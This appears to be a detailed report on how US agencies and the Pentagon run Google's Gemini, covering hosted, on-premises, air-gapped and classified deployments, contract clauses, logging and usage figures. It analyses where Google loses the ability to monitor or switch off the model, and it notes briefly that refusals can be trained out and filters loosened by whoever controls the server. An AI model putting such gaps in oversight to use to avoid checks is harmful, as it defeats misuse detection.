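# Gemini for governments, defense and air-gapped data centers

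## The ways a government can run Gemini

Gemini is a family of large AI models from Google that take in text, images, audio and video and produce text and code. Google sells Gemini to governments as well as to companies and the public, and a government can run it in more than one place. The simplest way is over the internet, where officials use a web page or an app and machines in Google's data centers do the computing. Google also puts Gemini on machines in the customer's data center through Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), which combines cloud software with certified hardware for use outside Google's sites. Shirodkar (2025), the Google vice president in charge of GDC, announced in April 2025 that Gemini would run on it. Some GDC installations are connected, meaning that they keep a link to Google Cloud for management. Others are air-gapped, with no connection to Google or the public internet.

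In the United States, civilian agencies buy a package called Gemini for Government through the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has offered Gemini since December 2025 on GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform for unclassified work. On 1 May 2026 the department announced that Google and seven other firms would also deploy their AI on its classified networks.

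Moving Gemini out of Google's cloud appeals to customers with secrets because Google sees less. But it can also remove some of Google's ways of noticing or stopping misuse.

### Weights, prompts and logs

A model such as Gemini consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that Google adjusts during training until the model's answers are good enough. The weights are stored as files, which an operator loads onto specialized chips to run the model. Anyone with a usable copy can therefore run the model without Google's help. They can also retrain it until it stops refusing requests, because the trained refusals are part of the weights. Safety filters are separate software that blocks prompts or outputs in set categories. Whoever controls the server can loosen a filter without changing the weights.

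When Google hosts the model, the weights stay on Google's machines and only text and other data travel. An official's application encrypts the prompt and sends it to a Google Cloud address. Google checks which customer account the request belongs to and passes it to machines that hold the weights. Processing happens in the region the customer chose, or may happen in any region if the customer uses Google's "global" address. The machines split the prompt into tokens (words and fragments of words), compute the reply one token at a time, and send it back.

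According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google by default caches inputs and outputs in memory for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. For some models, it also keeps data derived from the inputs in encrypted storage for the same period. Customers can turn both off. A separate feature, off by default, logs requests and responses to a database table. With the Interactions API, an interface for conversations of several turns, Google stores the prompts, responses and conversation state unless the customer's request tells it not to. Some features store data that customers cannot opt out of. For example, if the model uses Google Search, Google keeps the queries for up to three days. Google also promises not to train models on customer data without permission.

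Abuse monitoring is a separate process in which Google's employees may read what a user typed. Google Cloud describes these steps for most of its own models. Automated classifiers look for signs that a customer is breaking the usage rules. If they flag something that needs investigation, Google may log the prompts and keep them for up to 90 days. Authorized employees may then read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain. If the customer does not fix the problem, or the abuse is severe, Google may suspend or end the customer's access.

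That process applies to customers on Google Cloud's standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated contract, called a Cloud Master Agreement, are exempt from the prompt logging by default. For a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model labeled "Cyber Permissive", Google may log both prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Those logs are kept in the customer's own environment, and no human at Google reviews them by default if the customer has a Master Agreement. In many cases, then, Google has agreed not to look at customers' prompts even in its own data centers, where it has the technical means to do so.

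### Secrecy levels and approvals

US officials sort information by the damage its disclosure would do. Most government work is unclassified, including public web pages, personnel files and much sensitive planning. DW explains that classified information has three main levels, from lowest to highest: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. By the government's definitions, disclosing Secret information could cause serious damage to national security, and disclosing Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. The military handles both on networks separate from the public internet.

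Before an agency can use a new system, a senior official must sign an authority to operate, a formal decision to accept the risk of running that system with particular data. Under the government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), assessors check a cloud service once against a common list of security controls, and agencies reuse the result in their own decisions. FedRAMP High, the strictest standard list, is meant for unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm, such as law enforcement or health records. Dahut (2025), in *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’*, described the package as FedRAMP High-authorized and part of Google's accredited commercial cloud.

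The Department of Defense adds its own scale of impact levels for cloud services. Level 2 is for information cleared for public release, and levels 4 and 5 are for controlled but unclassified information. Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers information up to Secret. Impact Level 7 (IL7) is vaguer, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. The Defense Information Systems Agency issues a provisional authorization when a cloud service meets a level's requirements. A military organization that wants to use the service still needs its own authority to operate.

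Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services in scope for Google's IL6 provisional authorization. There is less public evidence for Top Secret work. In *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, Palmer announced that the air-gapped platform, then called GDC Hosted, could host Secret and Top Secret missions for the intelligence agencies and Top Secret missions for the Department of Defense. The AI services Palmer listed were tools such as translation, speech-to-text and the reading of scanned text, and did not include Gemini. According to Techzine's *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed Cloud*, the platform already had its approval when Google announced Gemini for it. That approval is therefore weak evidence that any customer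 runs Gemini at the Top Secret level.

All of these approvals are meant to protect the government's data and systems, mostly from outsiders. An assessor who grants FedRAMP High or IL6 checks encryption, access rights, patching and similar controls, but does not certify that the model would refuse to help an authorized user do something dangerous.

### Four arrangements compared

The table shows who holds each kind of control. "Not public" means neither Google nor the Pentagon has disclosed the point in its published descriptions of the arrangement.

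| Arrangement | Who owns the building | Who operates the machines | Who can read prompts | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | Google | Google | The customer; authorized Google employees for flagged prompts, unless the contract exempts the customer | Google | Google; the customer can stop using it |
| GDC connected | The customer | The customer maintains the hardware; Google manages the software | The customer; Google describes the data as staying on the local network | Google, through the software it manages | The customer; probably also Google, through the link that the model needs to keep running |
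| GDC air-gapped | The customer, or a host it chooses | Google, a partner or both, under the customer's control | The customer; how far the operator's access reaches is not public | Google supplies new versions; the operator installs them | The customer or the operator on site; Google has no remote link |
| Classified networks | Not public | Not public | Not public | Reportedly, Google must help adjust safety settings and filters on request; the rest is not public | Not public |

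In the connected version, the customer buys and maintains the server, while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. Google runs the model inside confidential virtual machines, which use the processor's security features to shield the weights and prompts from whoever operates the server. Google also repeatedly verifies that the installation is genuine and runs approved software, a check called attestation. The two sides exchange a regular signal, which Google Cloud calls a heartbeat. If it stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, for example because the customer disconnects the server, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. This seems to mean that Google could end the service by not responding, although it presents the mechanism as a security check and not as a way to enforce its usage rules.

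The air-gapped version has no such signal. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, staff download the software on a machine with internet access, carry it in on a portable drive, and compare a checksum (a short code computed from the file) to confirm that it wasn't altered on the way. The system also computes its bills inside the air-gapped environment. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* says that usage information is therefore not visible in the company's online console, and describes the product as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity".

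Google's employees may still work inside an air-gapped installation. Google, a trusted partner or both can operate it, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, and the customer can set conditions on the operators' citizenship and security clearances. Google describes continuous monitoring and audit logs for the sites it operates, so a cleared Google employee on site may see much that the company's headquarters cannot.

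It is less clear how much of the prompts such an operator sees. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* assigns infrastructure operators to monitor security alerts and logs and apply updates, while platform administrators manage access to the system and also view logs. Google does not specify there whether those logs contain what users typed, and says every organization divides the roles differently. The monitoring it describes is meant to detect intruders and faults. Whether anyone also checks for misuse by authorized users depends on the customer, or on a contract that outsiders have not seen.

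The table has the least information on classified use. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names the eight firms and states that they will provide resources to deploy their AI at both IL6 and IL7 "for lawful operational use", but it does not name the infrastructure on which Gemini would run. Air-gapped GDC is an obvious candidate because Gemini on GDC already falls within an IL6 authorization. But Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which also run clouds for classified work, are on the same list, and the announcement does not rule out running Google's models on another company's machines. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon also did not disclose when the models would become available or how much, if anything, it was paying. Some of the firms were still settling the details of their contracts.

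The public details of Google's contract come from a report in The Information, which cited one person familiar with the deal. According to TradingPedia's summary, *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), the contract requires Google to help modify its safety mechanisms and filters when the government asks, and gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions about operations. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is accurate, the government can influence how the safety filters behave, but it remains unclear who is technically able to alter the weights and whether Google could shut the system down.

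### Google's own rules

Two Google documents are relevant to all four arrangements. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out protocols for detecting when the company's most capable models reach capability levels that could lead to severe harm, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for reducing that risk. Its security mitigations guard against theft or unauthorized modification of the weights, and its deployment mitigations, such as safety training and monitoring, guard against misuse or misaligned behavior of a model in use.

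Google published its AI Principles, a company-wide statement on how it develops and uses AI, in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone images. It revised them in February 2025. A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company uses "a consistent process" to review public-sector contracts under the principles and its acceptable use policies (Dennis, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*).

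A review of that kind takes place before Google signs, and safety training before it ships the model, so both can be complete by the time the machines reach the customer's building. Reading a flagged prompt or suspending an account happens later, and Google can do these things only if it can see or control the system.

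## Unclassified use in Google's cloud through Gemini for Government and GenAI.mil

The best-documented government use of Gemini is unclassified work on systems that Google hosts. Civilian agencies buy access through the General Services Administration (GSA), and military staff use it through the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. Google's contracts determine how far it may monitor for misuse, and in 2026 GSA rewrote the standard terms for the contracts it handles.

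### The GSA agreement

GSA announced its agreement with Google on 21 August 2025 as part of OneGov, a program for buying software as though the federal government were a single customer. Agencies used to negotiate separately and often paid different prices for the same product. According to *OneGov IT*, GSA uses the government's combined technology spending, more than $100 billion a year, to get one low price for everyone.

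For Gemini for Government that price is $0.47 per agency. It doesn't depend on how many people the agency employs, so it is close to free. In its announcement, GSA listed what agencies get:

- Gemini models and a search tool for an agency's own information
- image and video generation
- NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents that the user uploads
- ready-made agents, including Deep Research, which searches many sources and writes a report
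- tools with which employees can build their own agents

An agent is a model set up to carry out a task in several steps, often with access to files or other software. Dahut added that agencies can connect the package to their existing data and control which agents each employee can use. They can also pair it with Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers, to tune a model (train it further on their own examples) or base its answers on their own documents.

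The 47 cents does not cover Google's other cloud services, which agencies can buy at 20% off the list price under the same agreement. Discounts on Google Workspace, the company's email and office software, come from a separate deal, as Washington Technology's *GSA, Google reach agreement on Gemini availability and pricing* noted.

Besides the package's FedRAMP High authorization, GSA cited SOC 2 Type 2 compliance, which means that an independent auditor examined whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Neither replaces the agency's own authority to operate. In its buying guide, GSA's *Buy SI*, GSA tells agencies to consult their security staff about that authority and to try a product with a small group first. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current label for AI.)

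An agency orders through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts with prices that GSA has already negotiated. Google does not sell the package there directly, and the guide refers buyers to resellers such as Carahsoft, which advertises the offer in *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*. For now, an agency's contract may therefore be with a company that neither built Gemini nor runs it. GSA describes the use of resellers as a transition and plans to move more agreements to direct contracts with manufacturers.

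Little public information is available on how many agencies took up the offer. According to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, a GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access. Both figures cover all the AI companies in the program, and the 3.4 million may include people who have access but don't use it.

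### How long the 47-cent price lasts

GSA announced the offer as "valid through 2026", while Carahsoft advertised the price only through 30 September 2026. In August 2026, GSA's own catalog also gave the earlier date, listing the deal as $0.47 per agency for 12 months, expiring on 30 September. Agencies had to order by that date, and the price then held for 12 months, so an agency that ordered on the final day would presumably have kept it until September 2027. GSA did not define "through 2026" in its announcement, but it may have meant the government's fiscal year 2026, which also ended on 30 September.

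The deadline then moved twice. The day before the offer was due to lapse, GSA changed the date on its website to 15 November (FedScoop, *Google extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Two days after that date, GSA posted a new one, 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA's buying guide, updated on 25 November, still listed a price of $0.47 per agency until February 2027. GSA does not say in these listings whether an agency can renew at the same price after its first 12 months.

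Google's competitors have already switched to charging agencies by usage. In the same guide, GSA lists Anthropic's Claude at a 40% discount on tokens until January 2029 and OpenAI's ChatGPT at a 50% discount until December 2028. The GSA official quoted by FedScoop said prices would "eventually increase", so Google may follow once the current extension ends. By then many agencies will have built agents around Gemini and got used to working with it, so leaving would take some effort.

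### GSA's contract clause for AI

In 2026 GSA also wrote a standard clause for contracts involving large language models such as Gemini. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and would have sharply reduced a vendor's say over how the government uses its model. It gave the government a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

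Under the draft, vendors also would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply. This seems to mean that Google would have had to remove safety filters enforcing its own policies, at least for lawful requests, but could have kept refusals trained into Gemini. The draft would also have let the government run its own tests on the system at any time and suspend use until the vendor fixed any problems.

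Companies objected, and GSA published a new version on 17 June. The law firm Crowell & Moring compared the two versions in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June version dropped the license for any lawful purpose and limited the government to the work described in the contract and to the model's commercially available features. Under that wording, Google could argue that its safeguards are part of the commercial product the agency bought. The firm does not mention what happened to the rule against refusals.

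GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) does not list a return to the March license among the main changes, so the narrower license probably survived. GSA also softened its rules on political neutrality. The March draft required vendors to make commercial efforts to keep the system neutral and free of "ideological dogmas", whereas the final clause calls for reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity.

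The final clause kept a provision that industry disliked, under which it overrides a vendor's policies or terms of service where they conflict, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause mostly covers who owns government data, where it may go and what the vendor may do with it. If Google's terms let it store an agency's prompts somewhere the clause forbids, the clause would prevail. Google's usage rules may still apply to agencies, because a rule against writing malware, for example, doesn't obviously conflict with a clause on handling data.

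The clause also applies to Google indirectly, because a reseller that signs a contract with GSA must pass the relevant duties on to suppliers, such as Google, that handle government data for the product. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, which carries Gemini for Government, in an update on 6 November, so agencies that ordered earlier may still be on older terms.

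### GenAI.mil

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. The office wanted to adapt the companies' most advanced models, including agents, to military tasks. The ceiling does not show how much the Pentagon has paid Google.

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025. The Pentagon intended it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and Google's Gemini for Government products were the first to go live on it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force have since adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred general-purpose AI platform.

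Gemini on GenAI.mil has clearance for Impact Level 5, so staff may enter sensitive unclassified material, such as internal planning documents, but nothing Secret.

That boundary is harder to keep when a model combines many sources. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, described a hypothetical organization that gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness records and deployment information. If someone then asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the answer could be an assessment of military weaknesses that appears in none of the original documents. Lee's employer sells security products, but US classification rules already recognize that a compilation of unclassified facts can itself be classified. Users can't rely on a system's Impact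 Level 5 authorization to know when an answer has become too sensitive for it, because the authorization concerns the system's security.

Officials said at the launch that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini. The Pentagon never added Claude, because Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being allowed any use it considered lawful. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, both at Impact Level 5, so Gemini was the only one of the four on the platform for almost nine months. A War Department official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid dependence on a single vendor. As a side effect, users can now take a request that Gemini refuses to two other models without leaving the site.

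Staff have also used GenAI.mil to build agents, and in April 2026 a senior official said they had created 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The count does not show how many of those agents are in regular use, or how much they may do without approval. In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents into its work. He also worried that computing capacity would run short, and wanted staff to use models no larger than a task needs.

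### How many people use GenAI.mil

Officials and news outlets have published user figures for GenAI.mil that do not all count the same thing.

| Date | Figure | Source | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About 80,000 | James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense | Department staff using any generative AI, before GenAI.mil existed |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | The Next Web | Described as daily users; more likely everyone who had used it |
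| July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Defense One | Described only as users; probably everyone who had used it |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | Mazol | People who "have used" it |
| 22 September 2026 | About 500,000 | Mazol | People who seem to use generative AI almost every day |
| 24 September 2026 | More than 2 million | Defense One, citing a senior official | Users in one week |

*The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) presented the growth as a rise in daily users since the December launch. Mazol's account contradicts both parts of that description. He said that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, almost 11 months before GenAI.mil opened. They were using models that the Air Force Research Laboratory and other parts of the department had built.

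Mazol's remarks are also the best evidence that the larger numbers are cumulative. Harper quoted him as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel "have used" the platform, and that about half a million of those seemed to use generative AI almost every day. If only half a million people were near-daily users in September, 1.5 million were very unlikely to be daily users in June. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million users at the start of July, which fits the same cumulative series.

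The weekly figure is harder to explain. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported it two days after Mazol gave a lower figure for everyone who had ever used the platform. Mazol's number matches the one from July, so he may have been repeating an old total. The two officials may also have counted different things, such as people and accounts. Until the department publishes its method, about 500,000 near-daily users is the more useful estimate of how much its work depends on the platform. That estimate no longer counts only Gemini users, since by September people could choose ChatGPT or Grok.

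### What people use it for

The department presents GenAI.mil mainly as an office tool. It offers help with planning, policy, logistics and administration. An OpenAI source said staff could use the new ChatGPT version for tasks such as travel forms.

Writing reports to Congress is a more consequential use. Congress requires the Pentagon to report on many of its programs and relies on those reports to oversee the department. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) said in June that officials were proud of producing such documents with GenAI.mil, and that the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was encouraging staff to use the platform. A model can help assemble a long document from existing material, but it can also insert a convincing false statement. If the department's own reviewers missed it, a lawmaker would have trouble noticing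 it.

Some military uses go beyond paperwork. Captain Ryan Hetrick leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, which sends developers to work alongside military units. At a conference in November 2026, he said his team and soldiers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division had built an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for the White House task force on the soccer World Cup, cut the time for a report on events on the ground from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

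These numbers come from the person whose team built the tools, and MeriTalk gives no measure of whether the results were as accurate as before. It is also unclear how much Gemini contributed to them. The task force builds on GenAI.mil and two other platforms, including the Maven Smart System, the department's software for combining and analyzing battlefield data. Hetrick did not specify which of them these agents used.

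### What Google logs, and who may read it

Google publishes detailed rules for its cloud customers, but an agency's contract can change them. The table separates these general rules from what applies to Gemini for Government and GenAI.mil.

| Question | Google Cloud customers in general | Agencies buying through GSA | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Google store ordinary prompts? | For up to 24 hours in a cache that customers can turn off; longer for some features | The general rules, unless the contract changes them | Depends on the Pentagon's contract |
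| May Google keep and read flagged prompts? | Yes, on standard terms, for up to 90 days; by default no, with a negotiated master agreement | Depends on the terms that cover the agency's account | Depends on the Pentagon's contract |
| Where may Google process data? | In the region the customer chose, or anywhere with the "global" address | Where GSA's clause applies, generally at agreed sites or in FedRAMP-authorized services | In systems authorized for Impact Level 5 |
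| May Google train on the data? | Only with the customer's permission | Where GSA's clause applies, only if the contract expressly allows it | Google's general promise, unless the contract changes it |

The second row matters most for catching misuse. If an official asks Gemini for help breaking into a computer network, and the agency's master agreement exempts the agency from prompt logging, the automated checks may still run, but a Google employee would have no saved text to help them tell an attack from an authorized security test.

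In 2025, customers on standard terms could also use a form to apply for an exemption from the logging. Google Cloud did not store prompts for the accounts it approved.

Federal departments tend to negotiate their contracts, so it seems likely that many agencies are exempt. This is harder to determine for agencies that order through the reseller Carahsoft, because they do so under Carahsoft's contract with GSA, and the Google terms that govern their accounts depend on agreements between the agency, Carahsoft and Google. The Pentagon's contract may also differ.

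GSA's March draft would have required "eyes off" handling, under which a vendor's employees could look at government data only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident. The vendor would have had to log and justify each look and share the record with the government. It was debatable whether a suspected breach of Google's own usage rules would count as an incident. If GSA kept the eyes-off rule in the final clause, Google would have to justify reading an official's prompt even where its standard terms allow it.

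The final clause gives the agency more ways to monitor its own users. When a model works through several steps, for example by searching for documents and then acting on them, the system must give the customer a summary of its recorded steps and give administrators an audit trail. The customer can also turn on Google Cloud's log of requests and responses. The agency can use these records to investigate a suspicious prompt without Google's help. It can also decide that the prompt served a legitimate purpose, and Google may never learn of it.

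The clause also requires a contractor to tell the government about security incidents that may affect government data, such as leaks and break-ins, within 72 hours of discovering them. This reporting rule does not require an agency to tell Google when an employee misuses Gemini.

### What "not used for training" promises

Google promises not to train on customer data without permission. A model can memorize pieces of its training text and may later repeat them to someone else, so if Google trained Gemini on officials' prompts, a stranger could conceivably extract a sentence from an unpublished government plan.

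The promise not to train on prompts doesn't cover storage or human review. Google could keep a flagged prompt and have an employee read it without breaking that promise, because neither step changes the model's weights. An agency that doesn't want its prompts stored or read has to arrange that separately.

A customer can also permit Google to train on its data. An agency does this when it tunes a model on its own records, though the training applies only to the agency's version. GSA's clause gives the government ownership of custom work that a contractor creates for it, while Google keeps the underlying model. The March draft was more detailed and reserved customized models for the government's exclusive use.

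It is less clear what happens to the data the service generates about its own use. GSA's March draft counted logs and metadata, such as the time of a request, as government data, except for technical figures like token counts that reveal nothing about the government's use. According to Mondaq, the final clause excludes metadata and logs from its definition of a model's outputs. But *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes a new term, "Government Usage Context", for records that would reveal an agency's nonpublic activities or priorities. GSA had reason to worry about such records, because a sudden rise in requests from one military office at night could suggest that an operation was under way, even to someone who couldn't read the prompts.

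An agency also has limited means of checking that Google keeps its promise, since it cannot easily search the training data for future Gemini models. The clause lets contractors demonstrate compliance with written assurances from their suppliers and records of the checks they made when choosing them, so the evidence an agency receives is mostly paperwork. But a supplier has a strong reason to keep the promise, because breaking it would risk lawsuits and the loss of future government business.

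Protecting government data in this way may reduce safety. GSA's clause bars contractors from using government data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly allows it. This restriction probably covers the classifiers Google uses to detect misuse, so if officials found new ways to get dangerous help from Gemini, Google could not train them on those officials' prompts without permission.

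## Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud inside the customer's data center

Some agencies can't send their data to Google's cloud, even with contractual promises about storage and human review. Google offers to install Gemini in these agencies' own data centers. Shirodkar (2025) announced the plan in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* on 9 April 2025 and promised a public preview in the third quarter. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model (a leading model whose developer keeps the weights private) that customers would be able to run on their own premises. OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer this for their latest models at the time.

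Google made the air-gapped version generally available on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google uses that term for products it considers ready for everyday work. The connected version was first released to the public on 3 September as a preview, or trial, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). In June 2026 that preview was still the only release in the notes.

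### The hardware

Sambi (2026) explained in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that air-gapped GDC runs on hardware that Google supplies, while connected GDC runs on the customer's own. An air-gapped installation is a small private cloud, and Google lists databases, virtual machines, intrusion detection and encryption key management among its services. An installation can fill many racks, and since April 2026 one zone, roughly a single site, can hold six petabytes of stored files. To run Gemini, the racks need servers with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* that Nvidia's HGX B300 systems, from its Blackwell Ultra generation, became generally available on the air-gapped platform in October 2026.

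A connected deployment of Gemini can be much smaller, because it consists of one server. Google Cloud certified only one configuration, and Gemini does not run on any other. The server is a Dell XE9680 with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, two 64-core processors, two terabytes of memory, about 92 terabytes of drives for the virtual machines that run the model, and six 2,800-watt power supplies.

Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) advertised Gemini on the XE9780 server with Blackwell GPUs, and Sambi announced a preview on Blackwell for connected customers in April 2026. Two months later, Google's documentation still required an older server with H200 GPUs, so a customer who relied on Dell's advertisement could have bought a machine that the documented release did not support.

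Google also sells an air-gapped appliance, easily confused with the eight-GPU server, for use outside data centers. Google lists AI services for it including translation, speech-to-text and reading text in images, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*. Gemini is not among the services named there.

### From the order to the first prompt

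For the connected version, Google Cloud describes these steps:

1. The customer buys the certified server, installs it, and sends Google its service tags, which identify the machine.
2. The customer subscribes to an Intel service used to check that the processors are genuine, and gives Google the access keys when ordering Gemini.
3. Google uses this information to set up software management and attestation for that server.
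4. A Google technician visits the site to install and configure the software.
5. The customer sets up a billing account with Google Cloud and decides which accounts may administer or use the model.
6. The customer creates an endpoint, a local address to which applications send their prompts, and deploys the model there.

Dell offers to send its own staff to install the hardware in the customer's data center, while Google handles all the software. Google Cloud does not specify in these steps whether the technician brings the model or the server downloads it. Either way, a copy of the weights is then in a building that Google doesn't control, and confidential computing and attestation are the main protections for that copy.

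The air-gapped version runs on Google's hardware, and staff carry the software in on a drive. The customer can connect its existing login system, so employees don't need a separate Google identity. The platform's key management service requires a cluster of three devices from the security company Thales, which hold encryption keys on site. The air-gapped version must work without Google's cloud, whereas the connected version needs a Google Cloud project, a billing account and a constant internet connection.

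### What leaves the site

In the connected version, prompts and answers travel over the customer's local network. Google receives the regular attestation signal and performance measurements through its Cloud Monitoring service. According to the release notes, all but one group of measurements arrived during the preview. The notes don't list the measurements. Such data usually includes things like the number of requests, errors and processor load, so Google could probably tell how busy the model was but not what people were asking it.

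Dell promised customers a flat license per server with no limits or "tracking". Some measurements do reach Google, so "tracking" seems to mean counting tokens for billing. The flat license removes one common reason for Google to collect detailed usage data from the site.

Nothing leaves an air-gapped site automatically. The platform collects logs and raises alerts locally, and the customer chooses how long to keep the logs and can feed them into its own security software. In April 2026 Sambi announced an "AI gateway" for GDC, which directs each request to a suitable model, enforces quotas and logs every call. Staff at Google's headquarters won't see the gateway's logs unless someone hands them over.

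The people who maintain the servers may not be able to read prompts. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia's confidential computing on Blackwell keeps prompts and tuning data encrypted and hidden from unauthorized parties, including infrastructure operators. That is the suppliers' description of a feature then in preview. The encryption wouldn't stop the customer's own applications from saving prompts before they reach the model.

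The first connected release did not support individual user identities, so customers had to generate access credentials with a service account, an identity that belongs to software. This made it harder to trace a prompt to a person. If an agency put a chat page in front of Gemini, that page would probably have had to record who typed each prompt.

### Updates and removal

Google manages the software of the connected version, so it can send updates over the link and presumably decides when. During the preview, a customer could unplug the server on its premises, but had to contact its Google representative to disable a cloud project or service on the deployment.

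Someone has to bring each update into an air-gapped site and install it. Google advertised "zero-touch" updates when it launched Gemini on GDC. At an air-gapped site, this can only mean that an employee of Google or a partner does the work instead of the customer's staff.

There is little public information on how often these updates arrive, but the portable appliance's release history gives a rough idea. Google Cloud released version 1.0.1 on 7 August 2025 (*Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped appliance 1.0.1 release notes*, 2025) and version 1.0.5 on 22 May 2026 (*Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped appliance 1.0.5 release notes*, 2026). If Google skipped no version numbers, it released four updates in 288 days, or about one every ten weeks. The large racks are a different product and may follow another schedule. Customers may also install updates later than Google releases them.

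Updates can't reach an air-gapped system automatically, so the customer can in practice delay or refuse them, although its contract may require it to keep the system current. A military user might want to delay an update because a new model can behave differently from the one its staff tested. Delaying an update also delays any improvements it includes to Gemini's safeguards.

Google has published much less about how an installation ends. Its steps for the connected version end once the customer is sending prompts. Google retires models on its own cloud platform on a schedule, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives 19 May 2027 as the earliest date for retiring that model there. An air-gapped copy would presumably keep running after that date until the operator replaced or deleted it, since Google has no link through which to switch it off. Google also doesn't say in its installation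 steps who erases the weights when a server goes out of service, or whether it checks that this has been done.

### Who operates the machines

Google or a partner can operate an air-gapped site, while the customer's own cleared staff manage accounts and applications. One such partner, the Indian telecom company Bharti Airtel, sells air-gapped GDC to defense and government organizations in India, and its own teams manage the deployments on site. It advertises uses such as transcribing audio, detecting faces in video and analyzing call detail records, which show who phoned whom and when. These are sensitive uses for a government, and Airtel would be closer to them than Google. TelecomTalk mentions analysis with large language models but does not name Gemini, so Airtel may be using other models for it.

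The connected version gives customers less choice, because Google Cloud always manages the software and the customer is always responsible for the server. But by September 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* described the server as "dedicated Google-managed hardware". Google may have taken over more of the maintenance since June, or it may have used "managed" loosely for a machine whose software it runs.

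In Europe, Google plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a separate cloud product that a local partner runs. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reported in November that the partner can run the system for up to 12 months without any connection to Google, and can block updates in extreme circumstances. Customers can also keep their main encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure. These arrangements are meant to reassure European governments that neither Google nor the United States could cut them off or force a change on them. Google had not announced when Gemini would be available there.

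### Which Gemini versions customers get, and how late

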